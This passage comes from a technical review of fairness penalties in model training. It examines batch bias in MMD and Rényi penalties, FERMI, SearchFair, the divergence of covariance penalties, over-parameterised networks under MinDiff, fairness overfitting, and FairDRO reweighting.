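where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people from each group in the batch. If both groups had the outputs of B in the running example, the true value would be zero, but the estimate would average 0.015 with 64 people per group and 0.08 with 12. The extra term also has a gradient. It pushes the outputs within each group closer together, which does nothing for fairness and makes the model less useful. The push is strongest in the smaller group. In a COMPAS batch of 32, only about six people come from the smaller gender group.

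Leaving out the self-pairs and averaging over the rest removes this bias from MMD. The estimate can then be slightly negative when the groups are similar, but this is harmless in training. With the usual formula, the bias depends on the batch size, so the developer has to tune λ again when the batch size changes.

### FERMI: an unbiased version for any batch size

The bias in the Rényi penalty comes from squaring and dividing averages estimated from a batch. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, by Lowy and colleagues, avoids this bias by rewriting the penalty as a plain average over people. Its method, FERMI, uses a penalty called ERMI, the χ² quantity that equals ρ² when there are two groups.

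Let P_ij be the share of people who are in group j and expected in class i, P_i the share expected in class i, and P_j the share in group j. ERMI is the sum of P_ij² / (P_i P_j) over all classes and groups, minus 1. Each term in the sum is also the answer to a small maximisation problem:

P_ij² / (P_i P_j) = max over w of [2w P_ij / √P_j − w² P_i]

The maximum lies at w = P_ij / (P_i √P_j), and substituting that value gives back the left side. On the right side nothing squares P_ij or divides by P_i. Both are averages of predicted probabilities, and P_j is a fixed number that a developer counts once from the data. For a fixed w, the bracket is therefore the average over people of

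F_i(x) × (2w × 1[person is in group j] / √P_j − w²)

where F_i(x) is the predicted probability of class i. A random batch gives an unbiased estimate of this average and of its gradient.

FERMI keeps one number w for each pair of class and group. On every batch, it updates these numbers to raise the objective and updates the model's parameters to lower it. The numbers persist from batch to batch, so they accumulate information about the whole dataset. Lowy and colleagues prove that the method converges to a stationary point with any batch size, even one person per batch.

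Jung and colleagues used something close to this for two groups. They took the second algorithm of Baharlouei and colleagues and ran only the model's gradient step on mini-batches. If the weights are computed from the full training data, that step also uses only an average over people.

FERMI removes the effect of batch size on the penalty but doesn't give λ a fixed meaning. The numbers w can also lag behind the model, and because the true penalty is the maximum over w, a lagging w underestimates it.

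### What a very large λ does

Raising λ until the penalty is practically zero doesn't remove the need for tuning. It leaves the surrogate gap in place and can make the model useless, as zero covariance did on Adult in Lohaus and colleagues' test. With an unbounded surrogate, training can collapse above a critical λ.

Even a penalty that works exactly as intended leaves open which acceptance rate the groups will share. Suppose 70% of people are in A, and without a penalty the model accepts 30% of A and 10% of B. Suppose also that the features make the correct answer clear, so that every decision the penalty changes becomes an error. If both groups end up at a rate r between 10% and 30%, the added error is

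0.7 × (0.30 − r) + 0.3 × (r − 0.10)

This is smallest at r = 0.30, where the model leaves A's decisions unchanged and wrongly accepts 20% of B, adding errors for 6% of the population. Using B's rate for both groups would add errors for 14%, because A is larger and so has more people in the loss.

*On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms* (Lei, Gohari and Farnia, 2024) analyses this effect for standard demographic parity penalties and shows that when one group dominates the training data, the penalties bias the classifier towards the predictions for that group. In practice the shift should be less complete than in the example, because changing the predictions for people near the threshold adds little to the loss in either group.

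Weighting the loss changes the outcome. Jung and colleagues gave every combination of group and label equal weight in the prediction loss for every method they compared. They report that this improved both balanced accuracy and DCA for most methods. In the example above, weighting the two groups equally would give the same loss at every shared rate from 10% to 30%. Balancing also changes the scale of the loss, so the same λ has a different effect.

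### SearchFair: looking for λ by bisection

Lohaus and colleagues automate the choice of λ in a method called SearchFair. It puts the smoothed gap into the objective with its sign, without taking the absolute value or the square. An ordinary penalty stops pushing once the smoothed gap reaches zero, whatever the true gap is at that point. A signed one keeps pushing as λ grows, so that the true gap can shrink, reach zero and then favour the other group. The method works as follows:

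1. Train with λ = 0 and see which group the true gap favours. Choose a convex, hinge-based penalty that pushes against that group.
2. Train with λ = 1 and check that the true gap now favours the other group.
3. Train with λ halfway between the two values. Keep the half of the interval in which the gap changes sign.
4. Repeat the halving, ten times in all, and return the model at whichever end of the final interval has the smaller gap.

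Ten halvings narrow λ to an interval of about 0.001 and cost twelve training runs in total, including the first two.

The algorithm relies on a theorem that the gap in the whole population changes continuously with the penalty strength λ. If the gap is positive at one value of λ and negative at another, it must be zero somewhere between them. The theorem requires a bounded fairness penalty, almost nobody scoring exactly zero, and a strongly convex objective, which a squared penalty on the weights provides. But the algorithm measures the gap on a sample, where it jumps whenever one person's prediction changes, so the result is fair only up to sampling error.

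Bendekgey and Sudderth object that the search needs two values of λ with gaps of opposite sign, and that for some surrogates no such pair exists. Above the critical λ the objective has no minimum, and below it the gap may never change sign. Lohaus and colleagues state as an assumption that the two values exist. They write that 0 and 1 usually work, and their algorithm outputs a message that no search is possible if both gaps have the same sign. Their penalty on the weights guarantees a minimum at every λ, but Bendekgey and Sudderth answer that the weights can still grow large enough to ruin the predictions.

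A toy dataset with a single outlier shows that a model can meet the fairness limit and still be useless. With the raw score as surrogate, a grid search over λ found a model with a demographic parity gap of at most 0.03 both with and without the outlier, but the model's accuracy was 53% with it and 74% without. A smoother surrogate built from log-sigmoids gave 74% in both cases.

Bendekgey and Sudderth suggest raising λ gradually while tracking the true gap, and stopping once the gap falls within a chosen tolerance, which may never happen. This also works for non-convex models, though without a guarantee.

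Bisection is also hard to use with deep networks because training is noisy. Two runs can end in different solutions when their λ values differ slightly, or when only their random seeds differ. On CelebA, the DCA of Jung and colleagues' HSIC model had a standard deviation of 3.19 percentage points across seeds. With that much variation between runs, halving an interval ten times would mostly track chance differences.

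### Choosing among the trained models

A search over λ produces a set of models, some fairer and some more accurate, so the developer needs a rule for choosing one. Jung and colleagues use a 95% accuracy floor. Lohaus and colleagues describe a similar rule from Donini and colleagues, and the reverse rule, which picks the most accurate model whose fairness gap is below a limit.

The choice of accuracy floor can change the reported result. On COMPAS, the unpenalised model has a balanced accuracy of 63.29%, so a floor of 95% of that value is 60.13%. The covariance model that Jung and colleagues report has 60.31%. A floor of 96% would have excluded it, and they would have reported a different λ, presumably with a higher DCA than 7.58.

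A fixed percentage also lets a model lose a larger share of its advantage over guessing on some datasets than on others. With two classes, guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. The 95% rule lets a penalty remove about an eighth of the model's advantage over guessing on Adult and about a quarter on COMPAS.

Lohaus and colleagues used a simpler rule in their experiments. They set the fairness level to zero for every method and used five-fold cross-validation only to choose the other settings, picking the most accurate. When they tried the more elaborate rules, the older methods became fairer. But they argue that such rules make it unclear whether the penalty is responsible, because they may have picked a less flexible model that is fairer even without the penalty.

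Any of these rules needs data that neither training nor the final test uses. Suppose a validation set has 1,000 people in each group and the model accepts about 30% of them. The measured parity gap then has a standard error of about two percentage points. If ten settings all have a true gap of five points and their errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will average about two points. A paper that reports this smallest gap understates the true one, mostly by chance, and the gap on new data will again be about five points. The understatement grows with the number of λ values tried, so a fair comparison needs separate test data as well as similar search budgets.

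Thorough tuning takes many training runs. Trying one value per power of ten across the ranges used by Jung and colleagues means five values for covariance, six for Rényi correlation and seven for HSIC. With four random seeds each, that is 72 training runs of an image network for one dataset. SearchFair replaces the grid with twelve runs, but Lohaus and colleagues also tried five strengths of the weight penalty and, for their more flexible models, five kernel widths. If the search is repeated in each of five cross-validation folds, the flexible models need 1,500 runs per dataset, which is manageable because they are small and convex but impractical for most deep networks.

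### A benchmark in which tuning changed little

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, found that tuning made only a slight difference for two methods of fair training. They compared eight ways of reducing unfairness in synthetic tables of personal records generated under differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. The two methods that act during training had given modest results with default settings, so Angelozzi and Arcolezi tried 25 combinations of settings for each to check whether the defaults were the cause.

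Exponentiated gradient reduction and grid search reduction both enforce a fairness constraint by solving a series of reweighted classification problems, and neither uses a covariance, Rényi or HSIC penalty. For exponentiated gradient, Angelozzi and Arcolezi varied the maximum number of iterations (50 to 150) and the stopping threshold. For grid search, they varied the number of Lagrange multipliers (10 to 50) and the range they were drawn from. They kept the permitted level of unfairness fixed.

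The settings varied in the experiments control how thoroughly the algorithm searches, while λ controls how much fairness the developer asks for. Grid search reduction does its own tuning, because it trains a model for each multiplier and selects among them. Unsurprisingly, 20 multipliers gave much the same result as 30. The plotted results also come from only one dataset, COMPAS, and one type of model, an ensemble of decision trees.

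In the main benchmark, grid search reduction was mostly indistinguishable from no intervention, and exponentiated gradient narrowed the gaps only moderately. This helps explain why the settings mattered so little, since a method that barely changes the model will look stable under almost any settings. The study is better evidence that extra tuning doesn't make these two methods work well on private synthetic data than that fair training in general needs little tuning.

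## Why does the same penalty behave differently in different models?

A fairness penalty acts on a summary of the model's outputs, such as the groups' average scores, and models differ in how they can change that summary. A small linear model usually has to change some decisions to do so. A flexible model can often do it by becoming more or less confident about people it already classifies correctly. A network that fits its training data perfectly may have no unfairness on that data for the penalty to reduce. Some models are incompatible with certain penalties.

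### Which models can use which penalty

The covariance penalty uses each person's signed distance from a single decision boundary. A network that sorts faces into three age bands has three scores per person and a boundary between each pair of bands, so someone can be far from one boundary and close to another. Jung and colleagues note that signed distance has no obvious definition in this case. Computing a separate covariance for each class score doesn't help much, because adding the same number to all three of a person's scores changes the covariances without changing the softmax probabilities or the decision.

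With two groups, a model with the Rényi penalty is easy to train in mini-batches, but with more groups the developer needs a method such as FERMI to avoid the bias of small batches.

An HSIC penalty on features only works if the model learns features. Logistic regression computes its score directly from input columns such as age and job tenure. Its parameters don't affect those columns, so the penalty is constant and its gradient is zero. An HSIC penalty on predictions can be used with logistic regression, as Baharlouei and colleagues did.

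Networks also differ in the scale of their features. Jung and colleagues tie the variance of their Gaussian kernel to the mean squared distance between data points, so multiplying every feature by ten leaves the penalty unchanged. When they trained BERT, the gradients still exploded.

### Satisfying the covariance penalty without changing decisions

Lohaus and colleagues tested the effect of flexibility directly, by holding the data fixed and varying the model. They took 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples from Adult and trained a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of a person's similarities to a set of reference people:

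f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

K is a Gaussian kernel, and training chooses the weights αᵢ. A squared penalty with strength β keeps the weights small, so a larger β gives a simpler, less flexible model. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers with many combinations of β and the covariance threshold, and measured the demographic parity gap on the test data.

For large β, a tighter fairness threshold reduced the gap, as intended. For small β, the threshold had no effect, and the gap depended instead on β, which was meant to control complexity.

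Their explanation is that a flexible model can change its scores for a few selected people, which changes the covariance a lot and the acceptance rates hardly at all. For example, suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay a loan, and a classifier gets everyone right, with a score of 1 for each repayer and −1 for everyone else. The mean scores are 0.2 in A and −0.4 in B. If training raises the scores of B's repayers from 1 to 3, B's mean becomes

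0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2

and the covariance is zero. Nobody's decision has changed, so the gap in acceptance rates is still 30 points. The classifiers in this experiment used the hinge loss, which is zero for anyone on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size, so the change costs nothing in prediction loss either.

A linear model can rarely raise the scores of B's repayers without changing other people's scores, because training has to change feature weights that apply to everyone. A large β has a similar effect in the kernel classifier, because large changes to individual scores need large weights.

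Flexibility alone doesn't prevent fairness. Lohaus and colleagues repeated the experiment on Adult with the signed, hinge-based penalty from SearchFair, again with a Gaussian kernel. For each value of β, raising λ moved the model smoothly from favouring one group to favouring the other, passing through a range of nearly perfect parity. The same family of models therefore included fair classifiers that the covariance constraint had failed to produce.

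The heat maps from these experiments cover one small sample of one dataset. Lohaus and colleagues also ran a larger comparison on six datasets, where replacing a linear kernel with a Gaussian one almost always left a bigger gap under the covariance constraint. The difference was clearest on Adult and the Dutch census data, where the linear models had reached reasonable levels of fairness. On CelebA, the Gaussian kernel gave a smaller gap than the linear one, but neither gap was acceptable. Lohaus and colleagues chose β for accuracy, so a developer would normally pick these flexible models.

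### Above a critical λ, training can diverge

The covariance penalty can also fail by becoming too strong. Bendekgey and Sudderth study the signed version, in which training minimises

loss + λ × (mean score in the favoured group − mean score in the other group)

Nothing stops this difference from falling forever.

Suppose men are the favoured group, there are equal numbers of men and women, and one yes-or-no feature indicates whether a person has a particular occupation. The feature is "yes" for 10% of men and 2% of women, so for 6% of everyone, and a fifth of the people in the occupation have a positive label. Suppose training then lowers the weight on this feature one unit at a time.

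1. Each unit lowers the score of everyone in the occupation by 1. The mean score falls by 0.10 among men and by 0.02 among women, so the signed difference falls by 0.08.
2. Once these scores are far below zero, the logarithmic loss of each person with a positive label rises by about 1 per unit, because −log σ(f) is close to −f for very negative f. People with a negative label add almost nothing, since the model is rejecting them correctly.
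3. People with a positive label in this occupation are 1.2% of the population, so the average loss rises by 0.012 per unit.
4. The objective therefore changes by 0.012 − 0.08λ per unit. If λ is above 0.012/0.08 = 0.15, it falls with every step, and it never stops falling.

At λ = 0.2, for instance, the objective drops by 0.004 for each further unit. The decisions stop changing once the model rejects everyone in the occupation, so later steps make the model worse without making it fairer.

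For any feature that is never negative and is more common in the favoured group, the critical value is

λ* = (share of people with a positive label × their average of the feature) / (average in the favoured group − average in the other group)

If the feature is more common in the other group, the weight increases instead, the numerator uses people with negative labels, and the denominator changes sign. For surrogates other than the raw score, the denominator is also multiplied by the surrogate's limiting slope at the relevant extreme, which is zero for the sigmoid. Bendekgey and Sudderth's *Supplement* extends the result to features that can be negative. Each feature has its own λ*, and the smallest is the limit for the whole model.

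On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the smallest λ* was about 0.066, and training did degenerate at about the value the formula gives. Bendekgey and Sudderth trace it to the indicator for working in protective services, which they say applies to 4% of the data. The formula also limits how many of these people can earn more than $50,000. Men make up roughly two thirds of Adult, so the averages in the two groups can differ by at most 0.06, and the numerator is then at most 0.004. That is a tenth of the 4%. (Across Adult as a whole the share is 25%, so a tenth seems low for police officers and firefighters, and the paper may name the wrong occupation.)

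This also explains why the problem is hard to see in accuracy. Rejecting everyone with this feature causes errors only for those with a positive label, who make up at most 0.4% of the data. The problem is much easier to see in the logarithmic loss. If the weight fell to −1,000, the average loss could rise by about 4, whereas an ordinary logistic regression on Adult has a loss below 0.4.

A squared penalty on the weights may stop this growth only once the weights are very large. Bendekgey and Sudderth used a strength of 2⁻²⁰ to make the degeneration visible. In the example above, with a net gain of 0.004 per unit, a penalty of 2⁻²⁰w² would let the weight reach about −2,100.

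A single person can lower λ* a lot. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the average of some feature is 5 in the favoured group and 6 in the disadvantaged group. Half of the 200 people have negative labels, and their average for the feature is 4. Then λ* = 0.5 × 4 / (6 − 5) = 2. Now add one person to the disadvantaged group with a feature value of 1,000 and a positive label. The group's average rises to 15.8, but the numerator barely changes because it includes only the feature values of people with negative labels, so λ* falls to 0.18.

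The outlier that ruined the raw-score classifier in Bendekgey and Sudderth's toy dataset was of this kind. It lay at 1,000 on both features, far from all the other points, and the unconstrained classifier already classified it correctly. When they put the same outlier in the favoured group, none of the classifiers changed. Lowering that group's mean score then requires misclassifying the outlier, and the loss on the outlier grows as fast as its score falls.

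A penalty on the absolute or squared covariance can't diverge like this, because it is never negative. But a large weight on a feature that few people have may still be the way to match the mean scores with the smallest increase in prediction loss.

### Learned features make the problem worse

In logistic regression the features are fixed, so λ* is fixed too. The last layer of a neural network also computes a weighted sum of features, but the earlier layers learn those features during training. A network could learn a feature that is active only for men with negative labels. Nobody with a positive label would then have the feature, so the numerator of λ* would be zero and the objective would diverge for any λ above zero. Lowering the weight on this feature makes the model more and more certain about men it already rejects correctly, which doesn't increase the classification loss. The kernel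 classifiers could make the same adjustment.

Surrogates that flatten out for rejected people, such as the log-sigmoid, keep some protection. When the surrogate's slope approaches 1 on the accepted side and the penalty is on the gap in false positive rates, λ* is at least the share of the population that has negative labels and belongs to the group with the lower false positive rate. If that share is 30%, any λ below 0.3 is safe, whatever features the network learns.

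They tested the surrogates on three collections of images and text, each with sex or gender as the sensitive attribute.

| Data | Task | Network | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person smiling? | Wide 50-layer residual network | Random weights |
| Faces of the World | Is the person smiling? | The same | Trained on CelebA, first two layers frozen |
| Yelp reviews | Did the reviewer give four or more stars? | BERT | Pretrained on other text |

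On CelebA, the raw-score penalty degenerated almost immediately, and the mean log-likelihood was about 1,000 times worse than with the other surrogates. The failure was milder on Faces of the World and Yelp. Bendekgey and Sudderth conjecture that pretraining protects a network because the network starts from features useful for prediction. This is plausible, but the three tests also differ in their data, and the Yelp test in its task and network too, so they can't confirm it. Training each network from both random and pretrained weights on the same data would test it directly.

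The bounded alternatives also had drawbacks. A penalty that sums log-sigmoids never degenerates but gave worse log-likelihoods, perhaps because it penalizes confident predictions. The sigmoid was slightly less accurate on the large datasets. All these results come from a single train-test split because repeating the experiments would have taken too much computing time. The CelebA runs alone took 240 hours on a GPU.

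The CelebA result seems to contradict Jung and colleagues, who found that covariance did better than Rényi correlation on CelebA. The form of the penalty probably explains much of the difference. Jung and colleagues derived their penalty from the original constraint, which limits the covariance in both directions, and such a penalty would normally have a minimum at zero covariance. They also used a smaller network and predicted hair colour instead of smiling.

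Giving up learned features is one way to avoid the problem, but it makes predictions worse. On Faces of the World, kernel classifiers trained with SearchFair were much less accurate than the networks.

### When a network fits its training data perfectly

A network that classifies every training example correctly has no equal opportunity or equalised odds gap on the training data, however unfair it is to new people.

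Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, studied this with MinDiff, a TensorFlow training method. MinDiff penalises the MMD between the two groups' predicted probabilities among people with positive labels, which is what HSIC measures for two groups. The task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Only 6% of the blond people are men, and networks trained without a penalty miss blond men far more often than blond women.

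They kept the data and the type of network fixed and varied the network's width (the number of channels in each layer). Networks with 11 or more channels in the first block could fit the training data completely. The table gives the equal opportunity gap on test data in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals over ten runs, and the overall test error.

| Channels | Fits training data | Gap, no penalty | Gap, λ = 1.5 | Error, no penalty → λ = 1.5 |
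|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | 48.8 ± 1.4 | 37.1 ± 5.9 | 4.7% → 5.5% |
| 7 | no | 47.4 ± 1.5 | 43.1 ± 4.2 | 5.1% → 5.5% |
| 9 | no | 44.8 ± 1.7 | 42.4 ± 3.7 | 5.3% → 5.5% |
| 13 | yes | 42.8 ± 2.0 | 43.1 ± 2.1 | 5.5% → 5.7% |
| 19 | yes | 44.0 ± 1.8 | 41.3 ± 1.4 | 5.4% → 5.5% |
| 55 | yes | 44.1 ± 1.6 | 41.9 ± 1.9 | 5.0% → 5.5% |
| 64 | yes | 42.5 ± 2.0 | 41.6 ± 2.7 | 5.0% → 5.4% |

The penalty cut the gap by 12 points in the narrowest network. In all the others it cut the gap by less than five points or not at all, changes about as large as the uncertainty. The training curves show why. In a wide network, the prediction loss and the training gap both reached zero after about 20,000 of 48,000 steps. The predicted probabilities of blond men and blond women were then all close to 1, so the MMD was zero and the penalty had no gradient. In a narrow network, some training errors remained and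 the penalty stayed above zero.

The evidence is weaker because Veldanda and colleagues tested only low penalty strengths, with λ no higher than 1.5, while Jung and colleagues searched up to 10,000 for MMD and HSIC. A larger λ can't help once the penalty is exactly zero, but it might have changed what the wide networks learned in the first 20,000 steps. Even the best result in the table leaves a gap of 37 points.

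The Rényi penalty for equal opportunity would also vanish, because it too compares predicted probabilities. The covariance penalty may not. If all blond people have positive scores, but the average is 5 for men and 8 for women, the covariance is still well above zero. Training would then push the model towards equal confidence for men and women, even though there are no errors to correct.

A demographic parity penalty, by contrast, can stay active even when a network fits the training data perfectly, as Veldanda and colleagues point out. On Adult, such a network accepts the 31% of men and 11% of women who earn more than $50,000, which leaves a gap of 20 percentage points. To reduce that gap, the network has to misclassify some people in the training data.

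If the perfect fit turns the penalty off, preventing a perfect fit should turn it back on. Veldanda and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. Early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out data starts to rise. Flooding picks a level b, and whenever the prediction loss falls below b, training moves the parameters to raise it again. They compared the models by test error after setting a separate threshold for each group, so that the equal opportunity gap was at most ten points. For the widest network on CelebA the errors were

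- 5.76% without a penalty
- 6.07% with the penalty
- 4.70% with the penalty and early stopping
- 4.67% with the penalty and flooding at b = 0.1.

In the narrowest network, neither addition made a clear difference. How well each method works also depends on the data. On Waterbirds, a set of artificially combined pictures of birds and backgrounds, early stopping and weight decay helped a lot and flooding only a little. Changing the early stopping criterion to the total loss, including the fairness penalty, raised the widest network's error on CelebA from 4.70% to 6.80%. Each of these results combines a regulariser with the penalty, so part of the gain may come from the regulariser alone.

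### Fairness that doesn't carry over to new data

The best-known evidence that fairness gaps can return on test data comes from *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. Cherepanova and colleagues trained a 121-layer network to detect five conditions in CheXpert, a collection of more than 220,000 chest X-rays. They compared men and women by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. They used three penalties related to those in the earlier sections. One equalises the groups' prediction losses, and the other two compare average predicted probabilities. The table shows the difference in AUC between the sexes, averaged over the five conditions.

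| Penalty | Training data | Validation data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Acceptance ratio | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that the networks overfit the fairness objective and that penalties can make a model less fair than no penalty. The test data has only 234 images, too few to support the second claim, while the validation data has about 45,000. If 30 of the roughly 117 test images for each sex show a condition, an AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.05, and the difference in AUC between the sexes has a standard error of about 0.07. On the validation data, the gap never exceeded 0.011 for any of these models. The unpenalised network was already nearly fair there, so the penalties had little unfairness to remove.

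The penalties were also applied to the validation set instead of the training set, because the network hasn't memorised the validation set at the start. The average gap on the test data was between 0.054 and 0.091, no better than without a penalty, and the gap on the validation set didn't shrink either. This suggests that the penalties were poor stand-ins for the difference in AUC, whether or not overfitting also played a role.

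In a clearer experiment on face recognition, they trained a 152-layer network on CelebA with a stricter separation requirement for women, whom the network recognised less accurately than men. The accuracy gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people in the training data, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on photographs of people the network had never seen.

With a flexible decision boundary, reducing unfairness on one attribute can also increase it on another. On the X-ray test data, the equal-loss penalty narrowed the gap between men and women for one lung condition but widened the gaps between age groups. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that similar images lie close together in a network's feature space, so moving the boundary to help one group tends to flip the decisions for whole clusters of people.

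A network can overfit to the penalty without memorising its labels. *FRAPPE* (2023) trained with MinDiff on Adult, using all the training data for the prediction loss but keeping the sensitive attribute for only 0.1% of it, a few dozen people. The gap in false positive rates among those people soon vanished, while the gap on the test data kept growing. With plenty of group labels, the same method gave small gaps on both training and test data. A large dataset therefore doesn't protect against this overfitting if few of its records include the sensitive attribute.

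In the COMPAS experiments of *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, some fairness methods slightly reduced the growth of the gap from training to test data compared with ordinary training, and others doubled it. Laakom and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the growth, which rises with the amount of information the trained model carries about the features and groups of the people in its training data. The bound contains the factor

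1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2)

where n_A and n_B are the group sizes. For a fixed total this factor is smallest when the groups are equal. With the twenty-to-one groups of Bank Marketing, it is about 5.5 times as large as it would be with two equal groups.

A theorem in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) sets similar conditions for a parity gap measured on training data to carry over to the population. The information in the model about its training sample must grow more slowly than the sample, and no group's share of the population may shrink towards zero. A small linear model with a fixed number of weights easily meets the first condition, but a network that can memorise its training data may not.

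### Recent tests that vary the architecture

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares residual networks with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers on the same seven datasets. The larger networks performed slightly better overall, but not consistently better for the worst-off group, and size didn't reliably improve fairness. Model size generally had the least effect of the settings tested, so the paper recommends fixing a moderate size and using the tuning budget for optimisation settings.

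This doesn't conflict with the results on width. Even the 18-layer network is large, and in Veldanda and colleagues' experiments the penalty's effect changed most between very narrow networks and those just able to fit the training data. Among the networks that could fit the data, the gap with the penalty stayed between 41 and 43 points. However, the benchmark compares model sizes without testing whether a given penalty acts differently at each size.

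*Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) varies both the architecture and the distance measure. It reports low unfairness for an 18-layer residual network, a 121-layer DenseNet and a vision transformer, with the transformer the most accurate. MMD and the Wasserstein distance gave more stable control than f-divergences. However, the method learns a separate probability distribution for each group and pulls these distributions towards a common centre, so its MMD term isn't a penalty on the dependence between a model's outputs and the sensitive attribute.

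The controlled evidence that a penalty's effect depends on the model therefore comes mainly from the older experiments, which cover covariance in kernel classifiers and MMD in networks of different widths. Neither tested Rényi correlation. For two groups, its usual form compares average probabilities, so a flexible model can probably satisfy it by changing people's probabilities without moving them across the threshold. An experiment like the one on Adult, with the Rényi penalty in place of the covariance constraint, could measure how often this happens.

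## What can be used in place of a surrogate penalty?

A training procedure can use the true rates of hard decisions wherever it doesn't need their gradient. FairDRO uses them to set each group's weight in the loss, and constrained training uses them to set how strongly to enforce the fairness constraint. Both still update the model using the gradient of a smooth function, so a surrogate remains in a smaller role. Setting a separate threshold for each group after training removes the surrogate from the fairness step. On tabular data about people, this simple method has matched or beaten fairness-aware training, but the decision-maker has to know each person's group.

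### From accuracy gaps to group weights

Jung and colleagues proposed FairDRO, a reweighting method, alongside their comparison of penalties. It is named after distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to perform well under the worst of a set of possible weightings of the data.

Take the people with one true label, in m groups with error rates L₁ to L_m, and let Δ be the largest difference between any two of these rates. Averaged over the labels, Δ is the DCA. If every group counts equally, the variance of the error rates is

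variance = (1/(2m²)) × Σ (L_a − L_b)²

where the sum runs over all m² ordered pairs of groups. No term in the sum exceeds Δ², so the variance is at most Δ²/2. The sum also includes the pair with the largest difference, so the variance is at least Δ²/(2m²). Taking square roots and rearranging gives

√2 × (standard deviation) ≤ Δ ≤ √2 × m × (standard deviation)

The gap is therefore zero exactly when the standard deviation is zero, and a small standard deviation means a small gap. With two groups, the gap is twice the standard deviation. In the running example, the classifier wrongly rejects all repayers in A and 15% of those in B, so the standard deviation is 0.425 and the gap is 0.85.

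Now give each group a weight q_a, with the weights adding up to 1, and choose the weights that make Σ q_a L_a as large as possible. Without a limit the total could grow forever, so FairDRO requires

m × Σ (q_a − 1/m)² ≤ ρ

where ρ is a number the developer sets. The weighted total equals the average error rate plus Σ (q_a − 1/m)(L_a − average). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this last sum is largest when each weight departs from 1/m in proportion to how far the group's error rate departs from the average. The maximum is

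average error rate + √ρ × (standard deviation)

Minimising the worst-case weighted error is the same as minimising the average error plus a fairness penalty, so a set of weights on groups can replace the penalty.

With two groups, the group with more errors gets the weight (1 + √ρ)/2 and the group with fewer errors gets (1 − √ρ)/2. At ρ = 4 these weights are 1.5 and −0.5. For the repayers in the running example, the weighted total is 1.5 × 1.00 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 1.425, which matches 0.575 + 2 × 0.425. When ρ is above 1, the group with fewer errors gets a negative weight, so training pushes the model to do worse on that group.

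The penalty on Δ therefore has strength √ρ/2 for two groups. Jung and colleagues give its strength as √ρ times a constant between √2 and √2 × m, but they seem to have inverted the constant, because their inequalities put it between 1/(√2 × m) and 1/√2. The parameter ρ needs tuning, just as λ does, and they searched values of ρ from 0.01 to 100.

### A surrogate remains in the model update

FairDRO alternates between two steps:

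1. For one pass through the data, it updates the model by gradient descent on the cross-entropy (the logarithmic loss), with each combination of group and label weighted by its current q. Every batch contains equal numbers from each combination.
2. It counts the actual errors of each group on the whole training set, computes the worst-case weights from the formula, and moves the current weights towards them.

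Counting errors over the whole training set avoids the batch bias that affects Rényi correlation and HSIC. The weights also stay unequal as long as the true error rates differ, whereas a penalty on average probabilities stops affecting training once the averages match.

The cross-entropy still determines how the model responds to the weights. Jung and colleagues argue that this is safe because cross-entropy is an upper bound on the number of errors, but they note that the argument requires all the weights to be positive. With a negative weight, the objective can fall without limit as the model becomes more wrong about the better-off group, much as the signed covariance penalty can. Recomputing the weights limits this problem, because a group whose errors keep rising soon stops being the better-off one.

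With two groups, the formula depends only on which group has more errors, not on how many more, so the weights would jump between 1.5 and −0.5 each time the other group came to have more errors. In step 2, Jung and colleagues let the weights move freely at first and less and less as training goes on. Without this smoothing, the weights oscillated on COMPAS, and DCA on Adult was 5.76 instead of 1.99.

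FairDRO probably can't help a network that fits its training data perfectly, because all the training error rates are then zero and provide no basis for adjusting the weights.

### What the ablation found

Jung and colleagues also trained versions of FairDRO with parts removed or replaced. The table gives DCA in percentage points.

| Version | Adult | COMPAS | UTKFace | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
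| No fairness term | 6.83 | 14.51 | 19.42 | 12.24 |
| Penalty on the largest gap in cross-entropy | 4.86 | 8.55 | 17.58 | 9.79 |
| Penalty on the spread of cross-entropy | 4.62 | 9.74 | 12.33 | did not converge |
| FairDRO with positive weights only | 5.76 | 6.42 | 13.75 | 7.89 |
| FairDRO | 1.99 | 5.20 | 14.25 | 7.07 |

Penalising gaps in cross-entropy directly gave a DCA of 4.86 on Adult, against 1.99 for FairDRO. FairDRO also did better than this penalty on the other three datasets, but its balanced accuracy on Adult was 1.2 points lower. The comparison doesn't isolate the harm done by the surrogate, because the penalty uses cross-entropy instead of errors and also estimates the gaps from small batches instead of the whole training set.

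On Adult, the gain depends on negative weights. With only positive weights, FairDRO did worse than the plain cross-entropy penalty. Negative weights also reduce the lowest accuracy of any group-label combination, from 77.4% to 75.6% on Adult and from 67.2% to 62.9% on CivilComments. DCA doesn't reflect this loss because it measures only the differences in accuracy between groups.

### Using the true metric to set the multipliers

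Constrained training adds each fairness constraint to the loss with a multiplier, and raises that multiplier while the model violates the constraint. Updating the model by gradient descent requires the constraint's slope, but updating the multiplier requires only its value, which can be found by counting the model's hard decisions. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, therefore use the true constraint to update the multipliers and a smooth version of it to update the model.

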